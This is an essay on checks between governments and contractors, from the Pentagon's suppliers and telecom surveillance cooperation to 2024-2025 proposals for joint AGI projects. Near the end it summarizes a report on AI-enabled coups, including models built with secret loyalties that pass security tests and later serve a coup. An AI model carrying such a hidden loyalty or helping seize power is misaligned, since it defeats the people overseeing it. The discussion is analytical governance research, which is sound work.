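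The 14 firms had hired fewer than two in every hundred of the more than 100,000 senior and acquisition officials who left the Pentagon between 2014 and 2019. But the senior people who do move often become lobbyists. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that 20 leading contractors had hired at least 645 former senior officials, officers, legislators and legislative staff as of 2018, and that nearly 90 percent of them worked as lobbyists (*New Report Exposes Path of Top Pentagon Officials to Pentagon Contractors*).

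Most of this movement is legal. The main restriction stops former officials from representing a company to the government on a contract they handled in office, but they may still work on it behind the scenes. GAO also sees benefits, since people who have worked on both sides understand each other better. It found only a handful of reported violations by former Pentagon staff in a decade, but this is weak evidence of good behavior because the Pentagon's inspector general told GAO that his office does not track the number of alleged or confirmed violations. Companies are often unsure which of their employees are former officials. In the 2006 count they reported 1,263, about half the number GAO found in tax records. In 2005 GAO described an independent review that found one of the largest contractors had relied too heavily on employees to police themselves.

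The counts leave out what officials do for a company before they join it, as the case of Darleen Druyun shows. As a senior Air Force procurement official, she discussed a job with Boeing in 2002 while still handling the company's business, including a plan for the Air Force to lease 100 tanker aircraft from it. In 2004 a judge sentenced her to nine months in prison after she admitted that, before joining Boeing, she had favored it in several deals and accepted a higher price for the tankers than she thought appropriate. Congress stopped the lease, which Senator John McCain had been investigating.

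### From 51 prime contractors to five

In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 industry leaders to a dinner at the Pentagon that one guest later called the Last Supper. Perry told them that the shrinking defense budget could not support so many companies. He encouraged them to merge and said that the department would reimburse some of the costs, a policy critics called "payoffs for layoffs".

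By the end of the decade, 51 prime contractors in aerospace and defense had become five: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. A prime contractor deals directly with the government and hires other suppliers. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) gives the number of American contractors left for each type of weapon.

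| Weapon type | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Perry was partly describing what was already happening, so the dinner is a weaker example of Melman's central management than it seems. *The Distillation of the Defense Industry*, a 1998 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that defense spending had been falling for five years and that companies were already buying and selling defense businesses at a brisk pace. Mullins, who has advised a deputy defense secretary, argues that foreign competition, financial pressure and smaller budgets would have shrunk the industry without the dinner. Civilian manufacturers were merging for the same reasons. She thinks the Pentagon's encouragement may have sped things up and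 spared some mergers the antitrust scrutiny they needed.

The effects of consolidation only partly match what critics of the complex would predict. The five largest contractors' share of contract dollars rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *DoD Contractor Mergers Upped Use of No-Bid, Cost-Plus Deals* (2018). In *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, Carril and Duggan (2018) found that as markets became more concentrated, the Pentagon awarded more money without competition and made more use of cost-plus contracts, which pay a company's expenses plus a fee. Yet they found no evidence that large weapons became significantly more expensive as a result. They infer that the government, often the only customer, was strong enough to stop the merged companies from exploiting their position.

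This gives the mutual-check view some support, but only on price. The Pentagon's report lists other dangers in relying on so few suppliers, such as weaker incentives to innovate and shortages of key equipment. With a single supplier, the government also cannot take its business elsewhere, though it can still refuse to buy if Congress lets it.

### When the partners disagree

In 2012 the Army planned to stop upgrading its M1 Abrams tanks for several years. It had enough modern ones and expected to save up to $3 billion. The government owns the plant in Lima, Ohio, where the tanks were upgraded, and General Dynamics operates it, an arrangement similar to those at Los Alamos and Hanford. The company and its suppliers lobbied against the pause, and Ohio legislators from both parties supported them. Congress added more than $400 million for the tanks over two years, while General Ray Odierno,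 the Army's chief of staff, said publicly that he would rather spend the money on something else.

Supporters of the plant reasonably argued that when a line closes, skilled welders find other jobs and small suppliers go out of business, and that no other American company was making tanks. Their argument looked stronger in 2022, when Poland ordered 250 new Abrams, than it had a decade earlier. But the Army had weighed the risk and wanted to take it, and was overruled by Congress and the contractor, the other two corners of Adams's triangle.

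In 2009, by contrast, all three corners of the iron triangle had supported buying more F-22 fighters but failed to get them. Air Force leaders had long wanted more, Lockheed Martin had suppliers in 44 states, and the armed services committees in both houses voted for extra aircraft. But Defense Secretary Robert Gates had decided to stop at 187, and President Obama threatened to veto the entire defense bill if it paid for more. In July the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove $1.75 billion for seven additional planes. Gates was also buying Lockheed's newer F-35 faster, which partly made up for the company's loss.

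Other large programs have ended over the objections of the companies building them. Cheney canceled the A-12 in January 1991, and the two contractors fought the government in court until 2014. Donald Rumsfeld canceled the Army's Crusader artillery system in 2002, although Army officials had lobbied Congress to save it. The Pentagon was already canceling projects in Melman's day, and Heilbroner's review mentions 68 that it ended between 1953 and 1968, after spending $10.5 billion on them.

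Nobody wins consistently by Dahl's test. A determined defense secretary with the president's support can beat the triangle, which fits Melman's account better than Adams's, but the tank dispute fits Adams's. Neither dispute fits Mills's account very well, because people he would have placed in the same elite openly fought each other. He could reply that they were arguing about which weapons to buy, and that nobody powerful questioned whether the country needed armed forces of that size.

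### Budgets and ordinary politics

The simplest reply to the critique is that military spending has shrunk relative to the economy. Defense spending was about 9 percent of national output when Eisenhower gave his speech and about 3 percent in 2000. It rose to between 4 and 5 percent during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and returned to about 3 percent by the late 2010s. This long-term decline is evidence against the idea that the complex sets its own budget. Spending has also followed events abroad. Adjusted for inflation, military purchases fell by almost 30 percent between 1968 and 1976, as the Vietnam War wound down, and then rose about 70 percent by 1987 during the buildup against the Soviet Union.

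Defense spending as a share of output measures what defense costs the country, but it is a poor measure of contractors' influence. The American economy has grown so much since 1961 that a smaller share can still be a very large sum. The Pentagon committed $273 billion to contracts in 2015 and $420 billion in 2020, when the pandemic added to the total.

Another reply is that members of Congress protect farm subsidies, highways and post offices in much the same way as weapons programs. Rosen noted that the military-industrial complex competes with agricultural, urban and educational ones, and sometimes loses. He also reported that defense profits were no higher than those in other industries, and that the stock market had risen on signs of peace in Vietnam, which counts against the view that business as a whole wanted the war.

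Military bases are a good example of this ordinary politics, since they involve local jobs but often no large contractor. For years Congress made it very difficult to close any base. In 1988 it agreed to let an independent commission draw up a list of bases to close, which legislators would have to accept or reject as a whole. Five rounds closed more than 350 sites. After the last round, in 2005, the Pentagon repeatedly asked for another, but Congress refused.

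Weapons differ from farm subsidies and roads in two ways. Much of the information voters would need to judge a weapon is secret, and defense programs come with claims about danger. Rosen thought that exaggerated fear of foreign enemies raised spending more than crude lobbying, and that the people who held those fears were mostly sincere, though their interests had shaped how they saw the threat.

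### What survives

Rosen had rejected the idea of a conspiracy by 1973, while accepting the essentials of Mills's theory. Salisbury adds that the waste and the gaps in military capability are evidence against a plan, because they look like the work of many people with conflicting aims. She also finds the iron triangle too rigid a model, since Congress, the services and the companies are each divided and their alliances shift.

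The evidence is much better for the narrower claim that contractors and their allies most influence which programs continue and where the work goes. Rosen wrote that the complex "tends to prevail unless the opposing political forces are fully alerted and mobilized". It took a defense secretary, a veto threat and a vote of the full Senate to stop the purchase of seven fighters. No president can do that for every item in the budget, so most programs never face such a fight.

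Critics were also right that the complex resists efforts to make it unnecessary. In 1964 Senator George McGovern and 30 colleagues proposed a bill for a commission to plan how arms factories and their workers could move to civilian production. Melman writes that the White House and senior Pentagon officials killed it. The American Prospect reported the same resistance to conversion after the Cold War, even though budgets were falling and thousands of workers were losing their jobs anyway.

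Eisenhower's fear of a scientific elite is the hardest part of the critique to test, because no one has counted the decisions that officials left to experts they could not question. It may also be the most relevant to frontier labs, because few officials could build or fully evaluate the labs' models.

This history supports the mutual-check view less than the canceled weapons suggest. When a program was stopped or a corrupt deal exposed, one part of the government was nearly always acting against another. Contractors fought to keep their orders and hardly ever refused one on principle, though universities sometimes did. In 1967 the University of Pennsylvania gave up Pentagon contracts for secret research on chemical and biological warfare after its students and faculty protested. Unlike a company in Lockheed's position, the university had other sources of income.

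## Telephone and internet companies as partners of the security agencies, 2001 to 2018

Telephone and internet companies, like the University of Pennsylvania and unlike Lockheed, earn most of their money from sources other than the Pentagon, so they should find it easier to refuse the government. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the security agencies badly needed their help, because they carried and stored the messages that officials wanted to read. Some companies handed over far more than the law required, while others went to court or redesigned their products so that they had less data to hand over.

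Two law professors have drawn opposite conclusions from this history. Jon Michaels of UCLA argues that private partners let officials escape the limits on government, while Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota argues that the companies now help limit the government.

### Michaels on private helpers

Michaels made his case in "All the President's Spies" (2008), an article about intelligence partnerships after 2001, and extended it in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). Officials want records of calls, payments and journeys, which companies already hold because people are less guarded with a bank or a phone company than with the police. Companies can also often obtain and share information "more easily and under fewer legal restrictions than the government ...", as he wrote in 2008.

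Companies find it hard to refuse when officials ask for help, Michaels explains in *Tech Giants at the Crossroads* (2018), because the government regulates them and buys from them, and nobody wants the blame for the next attack. Officials also have a reason to ask informally instead of issuing an order, since an informal agreement gives judges no order to review and leaves Congress little to find. During the Cold War, Western Union and other cable companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) copies of international telegrams in a program called Operation Shamrock, and the agency deliberately kept the arrangement out of any traceable document.

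Secrecy also removes market pressure on the companies. Customers might leave a phone company that shares their calls with the government, but only if they find out and have a better alternative.

In *Constitutional Coup* (2017), Michaels applied the argument to the whole federal government. He defines privatization broadly. The first part of his definition, as quoted in Take Care's *De-Privatizing Our Public Philosophy*, is "Government reliance on private actors to carry out State responsibilities". Pojanowski's review of the book, *Reconstructing an Administrative Republic* (2018), explains the reasoning. Federal agencies make rules and decide cases, work that the Constitution divides among separate branches. Michaels thinks that from the 1940s to the 1970s the agencies had a rough internal version of that division. Agency heads answered to the president, civil servants with secure jobs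 could resist the agency heads somewhat as judges can, and the public stood in for Congress by commenting on proposed rules.

Contractors upset this balance. A contractor who wants the next contract has good reason to agree with the agency head. The public also has more trouble monitoring a company than an office of civil servants. This weakens two of the three checks, and the president gains the power they lose. Pojanowski questions whether the balance Michaels wants to restore is a worthy successor to the original three branches.

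Michaels's book sets national security aside. Take Care's *An Ode to the Career Bureaucracy* (2018) argues that the book's warning applies there at least as strongly, since courts and Congress supervise national security work less closely. The essay also highlights Michaels's point that people worry about rogue contractors, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, but not enough about obedient ones.

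### Why constitutional limits often miss the helpers

The Constitution's guarantees of rights mostly restrain governments, a principle called the state action doctrine. The Fourth Amendment, for example, forbids unreasonable searches by officials. If a courier company opens a damaged parcel, finds cocaine and calls the police, its search does not violate the amendment. A court may treat a company as the government's agent if officials directed or encouraged the search. But the person searched has to show that officials were involved in this way, which is difficult when the request was made by phone and both people on the call want it kept secret.

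The Supreme Court established the third-party doctrine in 1976 and 1979, when it held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records they share with a bank or a phone company. Officials can therefore accept such records without a warrant, and Michaels points out that they need no legal process at all when a company volunteers them. In June 2018 the Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States*, which generally requires a warrant for a person's phone location history.

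Congress had filled some of the gap by statute. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires intelligence agencies to get orders from a special secret court for much of their wiretapping inside the United States. A 1986 law forbids phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving the government most customer messages and records. A phone company that helps the government without an order can therefore break the law even when the Constitution does not apply to the company.

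Companies outside these statutes have more freedom, and agencies now buy from them. Babel Street sold a phone-tracking tool called Locate X under contracts that barred any mention of its data in court records, according to AEI's review of a book by the reporter Byron Tau. In an intelligence report declassified in June 2023, the office overseeing the 18 US intelligence organizations admitted that it did not know the full extent of their contracts with data brokers (Chin 2023).

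### Rozenshtein on companies as a brake

Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) examines the companies that stand between the government and people's data, such as Apple, Google and Facebook. He thinks they have both financial and ideological reasons to resist the government. According to Lawfare, he was working at the Justice Department when he posted a draft of the article. He later filed a brief in the 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

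Companies can resist government surveillance by refusing voluntary help, insisting on every step of legal procedure, and suing when they think a demand goes too far. They can also design products that make surveillance harder and campaign for new laws.

Rozenshtein's main claim is that companies make the ordinary separation of powers work better when they resist the agencies, even if the companies are not wise or public-spirited. When a company demands a court order, a judge has to review a request that officials might have settled privately. When a company objects publicly, Congress learns what the agencies are doing. Resistance also strengthens the position of officials elsewhere in the executive branch who care about exports or relations with allies.

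He concedes that the same power can undermine democratic control. If a judge approves a search but the company has designed its product to make the search impossible, the company has overridden a lawful decision. He also warns that companies' opposition may win them trust they turn out not to deserve.

The two theories overlap less than they seem to. Michaels is mainly concerned with help that companies volunteer, which he distinguishes from obeying a court order. Rozenshtein describes companies that have stopped volunteering. The two scholars disagree about whether to expect companies to volunteer help and how much a refusal achieves.

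### The telephone companies after 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept international calls and emails of people in the United States without FISA orders, and to collect domestic phone records in bulk. Balkin (2008), in *The Constitution in the National Surveillance State*, writes that the program would have been impossible without the phone companies. AT&T began helping within days, according to *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a Harvard Law Review chapter on tech companies and surveillance. The NSA described the company in internal documents as "highly collaborative". Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, later revealed a room in one of its San Francisco buildings where equipment copied internet traffic for the agency.

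Qwest, which served about 14 million customers in the western states, reportedly refused to give the NSA call records. USA Today wrote in 2006 that the company's lawyers doubted it could legally do so without a court order. Qwest suggested that the NSA ask the FISA court for one, and the agency declined.

Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said that the NSA had punished the company by withholding contracts. He had an interest in saying so, because part of his defense against insider trading charges was that, when he sold his shares, he had expected secret government work to keep profits up. A jury convicted him in 2007.

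Qwest's refusal left a gap in the NSA's records but did not stop the program. When a Qwest customer called someone on another network, the other company would usually have a record of the call too. Objections inside the government had more effect. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials and the FBI director prepared to resign over the program's legality, and Bush changed part of it. The public did not learn of the wiretapping until The New York Times reported on it in December 2005.

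Customers then filed about 40 lawsuits against the phone companies. In July 2006 a federal judge in San Francisco allowed the leading case, against AT&T, to go forward. Two years later Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the president had authorized the company's help and that officials had told the company in writing that the help was lawful. The judge dismissed the cases under the act in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to revive them in 2012.

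Supporters of the immunity argued that the companies had relied in good faith on official assurances in an emergency. They said that if anyone had broken the law, it was the government, and that companies facing ruinous damages would hesitate the next time officials needed urgent help. But the 1986 law was meant to make companies hesitate. The lawsuits were also one of the few ways to get a judge to rule on the program, since people suing the government directly had trouble proving that it had spied on them.

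The companies' cooperation with the security agencies is the case that best supports Michaels's theory. It helped the government get around limits on what it could do itself, customers could not react because they did not know about it, and Congress later removed the penalty. Qwest gained nothing from its caution because its competitors were never penalized for cooperating.

### Yahoo's secret challenge

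In 2007 Congress passed a temporary law that let officials order companies to hand over the communications of people the officials reasonably believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo received such orders that November and refused to comply, arguing that they violated the Fourth Amendment rights of its users, including Americans who wrote to the people the government was watching.

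The FISA court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008. The company appealed and asked to wait for the result before complying. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate, four weeks of refusal would have cost Yahoo about $26 million and eight weeks about $446 million. Yahoo began complying in May and lost its appeal in August.

Yahoo's refusal delayed the surveillance by about six months. The case still gives Rozenshtein some support, because Yahoo made an argument that its users could not. They did not know about the orders, and even if they had, few could have afforded to fight the government for months. But the judges considered classified material that Yahoo's lawyers could not see, and they wrote an opinion that the government could use against the next company to object.

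Yahoo could not tell its customers that it had fought for them, so it bore the burden of resisting without getting credit for it. The appeals court published an edited opinion in 2009 with the company's name removed, and the Texas Law Review carried an article on the ruling in 2010. Yahoo's part in the case became public only in 2013, and the threatened fines in 2014.

### PRISM and the spread of encryption

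In June 2013 newspapers published NSA slides, leaked by Snowden, about a program called PRISM. The slides listed nine companies as sources of data, including Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple. Some early reports said the agency could directly access the companies' servers. *Cooperation or Resistance?* finds no evidence that companies such as Google and Facebook willingly gave it such access.

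PRISM worked through legal orders under the 2008 law that had also granted the immunity. Each year the FISA court approved general rules for choosing targets, who had to be foreigners outside the United States. NSA analysts then picked particular email addresses or accounts without the court's approval for each target, and the companies had to supply the messages. The NSA also collected Americans' messages when they wrote to a target.

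The disclosures hurt the companies abroad, where customers could not vote in American elections and had little protection under American law. Forecasts of the industry's losses ranged from $35 billion to $180 billion. That October, The Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were also tapping the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centers without asking either company.

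The companies responded with encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. How much this limits the government depends on who holds the key. Google and Yahoo encrypted the traffic between their data centers, which made tapped cables far less useful. But they kept the keys, so they could still read most customers' mail and had to hand it over when ordered to. Apple went further in 2014 with an iPhone operating system that Apple itself could not unlock. In 2016 WhatsApp finished giving its billion users end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient have the keys.

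Encryption completely blocked some of the NSA's ways of collecting data, but PRISM continued. The companies also lobbied for the law that ended the NSA's bulk collection of American phone records in 2015. But in January 2018, Congress renewed the legal authority for PRISM for another six years.

### Apple against the FBI

In December 2015 a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for his county government job, but agents did not have the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection and let the FBI try every possible code. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions.

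Nobody disputed the FBI's right to search the phone, since it had a warrant and the consent of the county, which owned the phone. Apple objected to having to build a tool that could weaken the security of other iPhones. *Cooperation or Resistance?* reports that Apple had complied with similar orders at least 70 times before, and links the change partly to the company's business. Apple sold devices and advertised their privacy, while competitors made money from analyzing their users' data. Apple published a letter to its customers and turned the case into a national debate.

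Later in February a federal judge in Brooklyn refused to order Apple to unlock an iPhone in a drug case. The day before the California hearing, the Justice Department asked for a delay because an outside party had offered a way into the phone in that case. A week later the FBI had the phone's data, and the government dropped the California case.

Apple stopped the government from making it write the software, but the search went ahead because an outside party supplied the help that Apple refused to give. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not asked all its own technical staff and contractors for help before going to court, and that one contractor had been about 90 percent of the way to a solution. No higher court ruled on whether the government could compel a company to give such help.

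### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon had far more drone video than its analysts could watch, so in 2017 it started Project Maven to have AI find people, vehicles and other objects in the footage. Google joined that September as a subcontractor. Most of its employees learned of the work in early 2018, and more than 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to leave "the business of war". About a dozen resigned.

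In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The company dropped both commitments in February 2025.

Project Maven continued after Google refused to keep working on it. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long worked for the intelligence agencies, took over a central part of the project, and Anduril, Microsoft and Amazon also worked on it. Palantir's executives publicly criticized companies that turned down military work. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the software that had grown out of Maven.

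Neither theory quite fits this case. Google had no court order to fight and no customer data to protect, and it faced more pressure from employees than from customers. Leaving was easier than resisting a surveillance order, since a company can let a contract end. It also had less effect, because several companies could write software to analyze video, while only Yahoo had Yahoo's email.

### When companies resisted

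Companies usually resisted government demands after surveillance had become public, or when they wanted good publicity. Western Union stopped sharing telegrams when a Senate investigation exposed Operation Shamrock in the 1970s, then resumed informal cooperation with the government after 2001. In January 2006 Google fought a Justice Department subpoena for its users' search queries, days before it launched a censored search engine in China. Commentators suspected that it wanted to repair its reputation. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with similar subpoenas, and Google eventually had to hand over some of the data requested. Yahoo and, according to press accounts, Qwest were exceptions because they refused to take part in surveillance that was still secret, when they could expect no public credit for refusing.

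Customers abroad gave the internet companies a financial reason to resist the security agencies. AT&T largely lacked this reason because its customers were mostly American. Companies also respond more to large customers than to small ones. Google scanned Gmail messages to target advertisements for 13 years over the objections of privacy groups, and *Cooperation or Resistance?* reports that it stopped in 2017 to reassure the businesses that paid for its services. A company whose largest customer is the government would have a financial reason to cooperate with the agencies.

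Apple could refuse government demands that AT&T could not, because their products were built differently. A 1994 law required phone companies to design their networks so that officials with legal authority could wiretap them, but it did not apply to Apple's phones or to most internet services. Product design was also part of why some companies sued over data stored abroad and others did not. Microsoft usually kept a customer's email in a data center near that customer, so it could easily follow a rule that American warrants do not cover data stored abroad. Google and Facebook moved data around the world and would have struggled to follow such a rule, so they had less reason to ask a court for it.

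Microsoft, which had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, won that case on appeal in 2016. In March 2018 Congress passed a law requiring companies to produce data wherever they store it, and the Supreme Court dismissed the dispute as moot. The refusal delayed the search for more than four years and moved the question from prosecutors to legislators, much as Rozenshtein's theory predicts. Microsoft got a more lasting result from a 2016 lawsuit over orders that barred it, often indefinitely, from telling customers about searches. The Justice Department issued stricter guidelines on these orders in 2017, and Microsoft dropped the suit.

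Such fights are a tiny part of the relationship. In the first half of 2017, Facebook received 32,716 requests from American law enforcement and produced at least some data for 85 percent of them. This doesn't show that Facebook was submissive, since most of the requests may have been proper, but it does show that companies choose their fights for their own reasons. *Beware of Giant Tech Companies Bearing Jurisprudential Gifts* (2021), a reply published by the Harvard Law Review Forum, says bluntly that these companies "are not our friends."

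Michaels proposes that the law treat the big technology companies as parts of the state, which would remove much of their choice about whether to help investigators. They would have to help when officials followed a proper legal process and could not help otherwise. They would also have to obey the privacy rules that bind the government. He thinks the companies might welcome this because they could stop guessing what their competitors were handing over. The rule would have forbidden AT&T's help in 2001. It would have done little for Yahoo, which lost in court, and it would not have applied to Project Maven, where the government wanted a company's engineers rather than its customers' data.

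## Proposals for an AGI project shared by government and companies, 2024 and 2025

Michaels proposed that the law treat big technology companies as parts of the state when officials want their customers' data. In 2024 and 2025, several researchers asked how closely the state and the AI labs should join to build AGI. Their proposals differ mainly in who decides when to train a more powerful model, when to release it, and who may use it and for what.

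### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and the leading labs to merge "voluntarily", a word he put in quotation marks.

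Aschenbrenner thought the military might end up employing the researchers, but he expected a less direct arrangement, in which the labs might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. The government would command the project and keep the military uses for itself. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. He noted that even this arrangement would give companies an unprecedented role in a weapon of mass destruction, since the government never lets them possess a finished nuclear weapon.

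Aschenbrenner's most practical argument was about espionage. He doubted that any private company could protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and he argued that the government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. He also thought that regulation would be too slow. If tests suggested that the next model might be unsafe while intelligence reports indicated that China had stolen the current one, someone would have to decide quickly whether to delay training by three months, and he wanted that person to belong to a chain of command.

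He compared a lab chief who controls superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to a businessman with his own nuclear arsenal. He pointed out that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders restrain the government's use of nuclear weapons, and that nobody tries to restrain it by giving private companies nuclear weapons too. Those checks have been tested for centuries, whereas he said the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably meant OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days.

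One of his footnotes weakens this argument. He wrote that a lab chief could stage a coup without the employees' cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them by then. But AI could also replace a president's staff and eventually many soldiers, and once a government no longer needs its generals, their refusal to follow illegal orders offers little protection.

Aschenbrenner wanted Congress involved in the project, whereas officials hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress and from the vice president. He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Otherwise he left the checks and balances for others to design, and complained that hardly anyone was working on them. He insisted that he was predicting the project more than recommending it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review of the essay, found no lab merger, no trillions from Congress and no use of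 the Defense Production Act for such a project, although some of his deadlines run to 2027 and 2028.

### Control by small steps

In August 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, argued against expecting a new Manhattan Project. The original project did not have to take over a trillion-dollar industry. Google and Microsoft have built their businesses around AI, and seizing their labs would provoke opposition from shareholders, courts and most of Congress. Cheng and Katzke also thought officials would fear ending the competition that had put American companies ahead. They expected soft nationalization instead, with full ownership only as a last resort.

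They listed thirteen sets of measures, many with precedents in other industries. The government could station inspectors inside a lab, as it does at nuclear power plants. It could require approval for large training runs or for important customers, as it does for arms exports. It could put its own people on the board and choose the executives, much as it did with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. In the most restrictive versions, a government agency would become the only distributor of advanced AI.

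Cheng and Katzke did not endorse any of these measures. Their forecast is still a problem for the view that government and companies can check each other, because a company can keep its shares, offices and name while officials take over its decisions. A lab might go to court over a takeover but accept an inspector, then a rule on training runs, then a government director, because no single demand is obviously worth a fight.

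Cheng and Katzke's forecast of soft nationalization is hard to disprove, because almost any new rule or contract would count as a step toward it. They allowed that a severe enough crisis could still lead to full nationalization.

### One project or several

Aschenbrenner treated the government project as inevitable. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, disagreed. Their paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a world in which a single project has absorbed all the Western labs with one in which several labs compete.

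A single project would remove much of the pressure on Western labs to cut corners on safety as they race one another, though some could persist between teams inside the project. Regulation might reduce the pressure between labs without a merger. Labs also compete to look responsible and to find faults in each other's models, and a merger would weaken those incentives. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution, but it could also persuade Beijing to merge its own labs. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it awkward to pause development near the end.

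There are also points for and against Aschenbrenner's argument about spies. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and better access to government protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might start earlier and be more serious. If it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate labs combined.

Forethought worries most about concentration of power. When several labs compete, each has the expertise to notice a rival's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to stay in business, which spreads the technology. A single project could keep its best models for itself. Merging the labs would also bring the project closer to the government. Any AGI project will work with Washington, but a single project wouldn't have to share the limited attention of the government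 and its one president with other labs. It would also get more of the state's other resources, and the two would become less independent of each other.

This is a good reason to expect a merger to lead to fusion even if nobody intends it. But officials who have to watch ten labs will know each one less well than they would know a single project, and may be slower to notice that a lab chief is planning something.

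Rules could limit a single project's power, for example by requiring it to let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or to stay out of political lobbying and the media business. The researchers doubt that such rules would last. A company that must sell its products to survive will keep selling them, but a monopoly will do so only while the policy holds. They ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no plan that comes close to being robust enough.

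They call it "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad, but guess that it would "probably" do more harm than good. They say that readers who are very confident in a merger should be less confident.

### Coups by officials, by lab leaders, or by both

In April 2025, Forethought published a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on the most extreme abuse, AI-enabled coups. It describes three ways advanced AI could let people seize power without the soldiers and officials they used to need.

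A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into their models, so that military robots pass every security test and later take part in a coup. A few senior people in the government or a lab could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design until nobody could resist them.

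A president acting alone has legal authority and an army but may be unable to alter a model without the lab's engineers. A lab chief can alter the model but needs the government to put it in charge of weapons. Together they have all these powers, and each can block an investigation that would have caught the other. A joint coup is therefore the worst case for the view that government and company check each other, because neither would refuse to cooperate.

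Davidson and his colleagues recommended that labs audit their models for secret loyalties, set rules against misuse and share their best systems with several other groups. They wanted governments to supervise the labs more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In effect this is a partnership with more than two partners, so two leaders who agree would still have to overcome a third. It is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's Project, which would bring the models and the researchers under one command.

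### Bostrom's company with shareholders everywhere

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), proposed that companies should continue building AGI and that people all over the world should be able to own shares in them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), first published that July, describes either one such company or several, based in the United States or elsewhere. In a preamble to a revised version, posted on the forum LessWrong in August, Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo", since present arrangements are a partial and imperfect version of it.

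The company would choose its products, customers and prices, and could forbid certain uses. The host government could ban a model or stop its development, require protection against spies, and tax or subsidize the company. In the full version of the proposal, it would also give up some of its current power by promising not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares. Other governments could buy shares, regulate sales in their territory and possibly seize data centers there if the US government broke its promises. Bostrom also mentions giving several countries cryptographic keys that would let them shut down the data centers if enough of them objected.

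He defends this as fairer than a national project because nationalization would exclude everyone but Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's population. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in the project and nobody else had one, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's stocks, which is still very unequal, but slightly less so than the national project.

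Those figures measure who owns shares, which is a poor guide to who controls the company. In Bostrom's illustration, shares come in classes with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and founders could hold some of the shares with the most votes. If 1 percent of shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1 percent would cast about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only examples and that voting rights would ideally be spread widely too.

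*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* compares Bostrom's model with a Manhattan Project for AGI. He suggests that his model could reduce extreme concentrations of power by creating "a kind of dual veto", because the corporation and the government would both have significant power. In the online discussion of the paper, he pointed out that a Manhattan Project would need only the government's approval. He claimed only a potential for better oversight, and thought this potential might be greatest under a very soft form of nationalization.

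Bostrom's paper also shows how the company's veto could fail. If there are several AGI companies and one declines to make a harmful product, another may make it for the profit. He sees this as a reason to have only one company, or very few, if both the company and the government are to have real influence. But the government would give his single company subsidies and tax breaks, and could also waive antitrust law and keep advanced chips from its competitors. Because the company would owe its monopoly to officials, it would find it hard to refuse them.

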